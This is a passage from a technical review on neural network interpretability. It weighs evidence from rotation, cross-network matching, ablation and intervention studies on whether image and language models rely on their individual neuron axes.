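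## Whether the network itself uses the neuron basis

A researcher who finds a readable neuron usually hopes that it is also a working part of the network. The fact that neurons get higher interpretability scores than random directions seems to support this, but the inference takes four steps:

1. Neurons match things that people can name more often than random directions do.
2. Training produced this advantage.
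3. Training did so because the network's computation depends on those axes.
4. The network uses a neuron for the same thing that people see in it.

Interpretability scores are evidence for the first step, and for the second if researchers also score untrained networks. They can't support the other two, because they measure only which inputs activate a neuron, not how the network uses the activation. Suppose the two-neuron layer had a third neuron that responded only to boats, but all its outgoing weights were zero. It would get a perfect score, even though removing it wouldn't change the network's output.

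The architecture also leaves open whether a network uses the neuron basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that a coordinatewise nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The next layer can also learn to use rotated activations, as AlexNet's retrained top layers did with almost no loss of accuracy. If a network depends on its neuron axes, it most likely does so at the nonlinearity.

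### Rotating before the nonlinearity

Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network, a Myrtle-CNN, which they had trained to 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the rest of the network on the same images. Then they rotated and froze the second layer, retrained what remained, and continued up the network. (Without the freezing, training could simply have undone the rotation.)

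The error rose with the number of frozen layers, by about as much as when those layers had random weights. Rotating and freezing one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, especially in deeper layers.

In the two-neuron layer, rotating before ReLU gives the dog image 0.71 on axis A and zero on axis B, and gives the image with both a dog and a car 1.41 on A and zero on B. Any weighted sum of A and B therefore gives the second image exactly twice the value of the first. The later step in that example must output 2 for the dog alone and 1 for the dog with the car, so no choice of weights can work. If the rotation comes after ReLU, the dog image keeps its value of −0.71 on axis B, and some choice of weights gives both outputs.

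Together with the AlexNet result, this suggests that a layer's nonlinearity has to act along suitable axes, but the next layer can receive the output in any orientation. This reading is tentative because the two experiments used different networks and datasets. It only partly supports the third step of the argument, because Brown's group showed that random axes are much worse than the learned ones, but other axes might be just as good.

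### Matching neurons across networks

If a task required particular axes, networks trained on it from different random weights should end up with the same neurons, apart from their order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) tested this in four networks based on AlexNet, each of which classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with it.

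| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Some neurons had almost perfect counterparts, but beyond the second layer most had no good match. Li and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned the same information but divided it differently among their neurons. They predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 of the 96 neurons were enough to predict a first-layer neuron, and 2.5 were enough for a second-layer neuron.

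The researchers concluded that the first two layers use a mixture of single-neuron codes and codes spread over a few neurons. This is indirect evidence for the neuron basis, because predicting a neuron from randomly rotated axes would normally take weights on most of those axes. The second-layer result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Predicting zero for everything seems to give an error of about 0.5, and the sparse map only reduced this to 0.39, compared with about 0.24 in the first layer. In the higher layers, even unrestricted maps predicted poorly, for reasons the researchers didn't fully understand.

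Brown's group asked whether wider networks agree better. They paired up the neurons of two networks one to one, choosing the pairing that gave the highest total:

max over pairings p of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎),

where Xᵢ and Yₚ₍ᵢ₎ are the activations of paired neurons. The match stayed nearly constant, far below a perfect one, as they widened a ResNet20 up to 32 times. Untrained networks matched each other better than trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. They concluded that networks don't converge on a unique basis.

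The choice of axes seems to depend partly on the network's early layers. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights, the later neurons of the two networks matched much better. This happened in ConvNeXts trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

### Adding a rotated control

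A low match between two networks doesn't show that their axes are arbitrary, because randomly rotated axes might match even less well. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones doesn't test that possibility, because training changes the whole arrangement of the activations, whereas a rotation changes only the axes.

Khosla and Williams made that comparison in *Soft Matching Distance*. They first had to fix a problem with matching each neuron to its best partner, which can make a wide network look similar to very different networks. If network Z contains copies of all the neurons in X and all those in Y, both X and Y match Z perfectly, even if they have nothing in common with each other. The soft-matching score requires every neuron to contribute equally, so it gives X and Z a similarity of only 0.5.

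They then gradually rotated one network's activations, as in the 2017 rotation test, and left the other's unchanged. The score fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. It fell for ResNet20s trained from different random weights, for a ResNet20 compared with a VGG16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the finding by Brown's group, because neurons in different networks can match poorly and still match better than rotated axes.

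The same approach works on brains. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report axes that are consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and artificial networks. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring, which might explain why a network or a brain would use them.

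### Small but consistent effects in language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the test to the residual streams of 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another on some of 627 sentences, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held out. They also matched the coordinates to brain activity, recorded by functional MRI while people read the same sentences in two experiments.

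| Target | Original coordinates | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variance, and 0.25 to about 6 per cent, but rotation lowered the match in all 12 model pairs and in all 12 models for both brain experiments. The original coordinates also matched linguistic features better, with differences ranging from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people associate a word with each sense.

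An optimised rotation did much better than the original coordinates for the other models and for the linguistic features, and somewhat better for the brain data. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the coordinates "partially canonical". They report that the original coordinates come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and in perceptual areas of the brain.

Most of the advantage comes from training. In pairs of Pythia models at five sizes, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 afterward. Much of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000.

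The researchers also fitted a linear readout for each linguistic feature and found that its weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates before rotation than after. This shows that a researcher can read the features from relatively few coordinates, but not that the model's later layers do so, because the researchers fitted the weights themselves.

In the residual stream, one of these claims can be true without the other. The transformer that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with separate rotations performed about as well as usual, so models can share axes that they don't need. de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam could cause some stream coordinates to take most of their input from a few MLP neurons, and so respond to the same things as those neurons. The shared axes in the stream would then be a by-product of shared axes in the MLPs.

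### Whether shared axes help performance

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task. A harder task has fewer good solutions, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble one another. The argument extends to single neurons where the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. It doesn't predict shared axes in the residual stream, so the result for language models needs another explanation.

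In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared axes improve accuracy. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, each with an extra objective that pushed one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

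However, their measure of alignment depends on how the activations are arranged as well as on the axes. Pushing a layer towards the reference helps it learn a trained network's whole representation, and pushing it away discourages it from learning that representation in any orientation. Either effect could change accuracy even if the axes made no difference. A better control would push some networks towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which keeps the arrangement but changes the axes.

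### Removing class-selective neurons

Intervening on a neuron is a more direct way to find out what it does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its strongest class and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 10 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.82.

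Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron's activation to zero and measured the effect on the network's loss. They chose zero because fixing neurons at their average activations did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. In a network trained on MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were also no more important than less selective ones. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

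If readable neurons are no more important than unreadable ones, the third step of the argument looks doubtful. But selectivity for a class is a narrow kind of readability. A neuron that detects wheels would get a low class-selectivity score if it responded to cars, trucks and bicycles. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. A network may also use a neuron heavily but still perform well without it because other neurons carry the same information.

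Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a neuron. They removed one that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

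For more than half of the neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective neurons tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, a relationship that overall accuracy had obscured. The concept-overlap score also predicted this damage, but less well. The researchers suggest that neurons matching a visual concept contribute to many classes, as a wheel detector would.

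Picking the worst of many classes somewhat exaggerates the damage. If removing a neuron changed whether the network was right on a random 5 per cent of images, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst of 365 classes with 200 validation images each would lose about 5 points by chance. The worst of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 50 images each, would lose about 10. The drops in the scene results are well above 5 points, but a 10-point drop on ImageNet would be much less convincing.

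They also removed several neurons at once, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. This shows that accuracy on each class depends heavily on a few neurons, but a similar search through random directions would also find some whose removal lowers accuracy more than average.

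### Removing random directions

Morcos's group tested random directions by adding random noise to all the neurons at once. Networks trained on shuffled labels were more sensitive to this noise than networks trained on the true labels. The experiment didn't compare neurons with random directions in the same network.

The reply by Zhou and Sun's group did make that comparison, and removing single neurons had the more class-specific effects, as mentioned earlier. To remove a direction v from an activation vector a, one subtracts its component along v:

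a′ = a − (a · v)v.

The squared activations along any full set of perpendicular axes add up to the squared length of a. Removing the neurons one at a time therefore removes the same total squared activation as removing the rotated axes one at a time, so neurons have no advantage from carrying more activation overall.

Sparsity gives neurons an advantage in this comparison. Removing a neuron that is active on 1 per cent of images can affect only those images, whereas removing a random direction slightly affects almost every image. If the neuron's images come from a few classes, we would expect removing it to do more concentrated damage. But removing the neuron does damage only if later layers rely on it, so the damage is better evidence that the network uses the neuron than any interpretability score.

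### Testing written explanations by intervention

The fourth step, that the network uses a neuron for what people see in it, is harder to establish. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's MLP neurons. They started with 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, in the top 0.6 per cent.

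First they checked the descriptions against new sentences. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the examples that fitted its description, and 50 per cent of the examples that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" didn't respond to Thursday in one test sentence but did respond to part of "Declaration of Independence" in another. Among these neurons, a higher explanation score didn't predict a more accurate description.

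The researchers then tested whether neurons affected the output in the way their explanations implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. While the model processed this prompt, the researchers recorded the activations of neurons described as responding to years. They then inserted those activations while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations.

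The researchers chose the neurons to swap in three ways and swapped between 1 and 100 per cent of the candidates. Neurons with the best-scoring relevant explanations did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, and somewhat better on numbers. Neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts did far better. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of these accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

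So there were neurons that mattered, but the explanations failed to identify them. This is stronger evidence against GPT-4's explanations than against the neuron basis. But Huang and colleagues needed hundreds of neurons to change the output reliably, and they found no task where swapping a single neuron was enough. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

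The experiment used other neurons as its random control, so it doesn't show whether neurons are better than random directions. Testing that would require randomly rotating the activation space, choosing the new axes that best track the concept, and swapping activations along them. It might take more of these axes than neurons to produce the same effect.

### Interventions since 2025

Newer studies have found neurons with much more specific effects. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that solves number puzzles by filling in cells on a board. On 1,000 boards with two cells that each had only one possible digit, the researchers fixed the neuron or neurons linked to one cell at their average activation. The model's raw score for the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4, and the probability of that digit fell by 0.59. The score for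 the other cell rose slightly, by 0.66. These effects closely match the neurons' apparent role, as the fourth step requires, but the task is narrow and the control is another cell.

Removing neurons has broader effects in general-purpose models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, removing the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important to one domain harmed tasks in that domain more than tasks in others. This held whether the researchers set the neurons to zero, fixed them at their averages or replaced their activations with those from another input. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies small sets of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model's performance collapse. When the researchers removed neurons at random instead, they had to remove nearly 10 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B before accuracy on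 all four of their benchmarks reached zero.

Both studies show that some neurons matter far more than others, but they compared those neurons with random sets of neurons, not random directions. Arora and colleagues, who found small circuits in the same Llama model, didn't test random directions either, because they compared neurons with learned mixtures. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) comes closer by comparing changes to neurons with the removal of a single direction. The neuron method changes activations only when they fall within the range associated with a concept. Removing the direction from one layer wiped out both the target concept and the others, and made the model much worse at predicting text. However, the researchers had chosen that direction to represent the concept, so the result is weak evidence about random ones.

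The 2018 reply therefore appears to remain the closest to a direct causal comparison, and it used image classifiers. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by taking one layer's MLP activations, choosing the neurons that best predict a behaviour, and choosing the same number of randomly rotated axes by the same rule. They would then change the activations along each set by the same total amount. If changing the neurons affected the behaviour more, with fewer side effects on other tasks, this would support the third step of the argument without anyone having to interpret the neurons.
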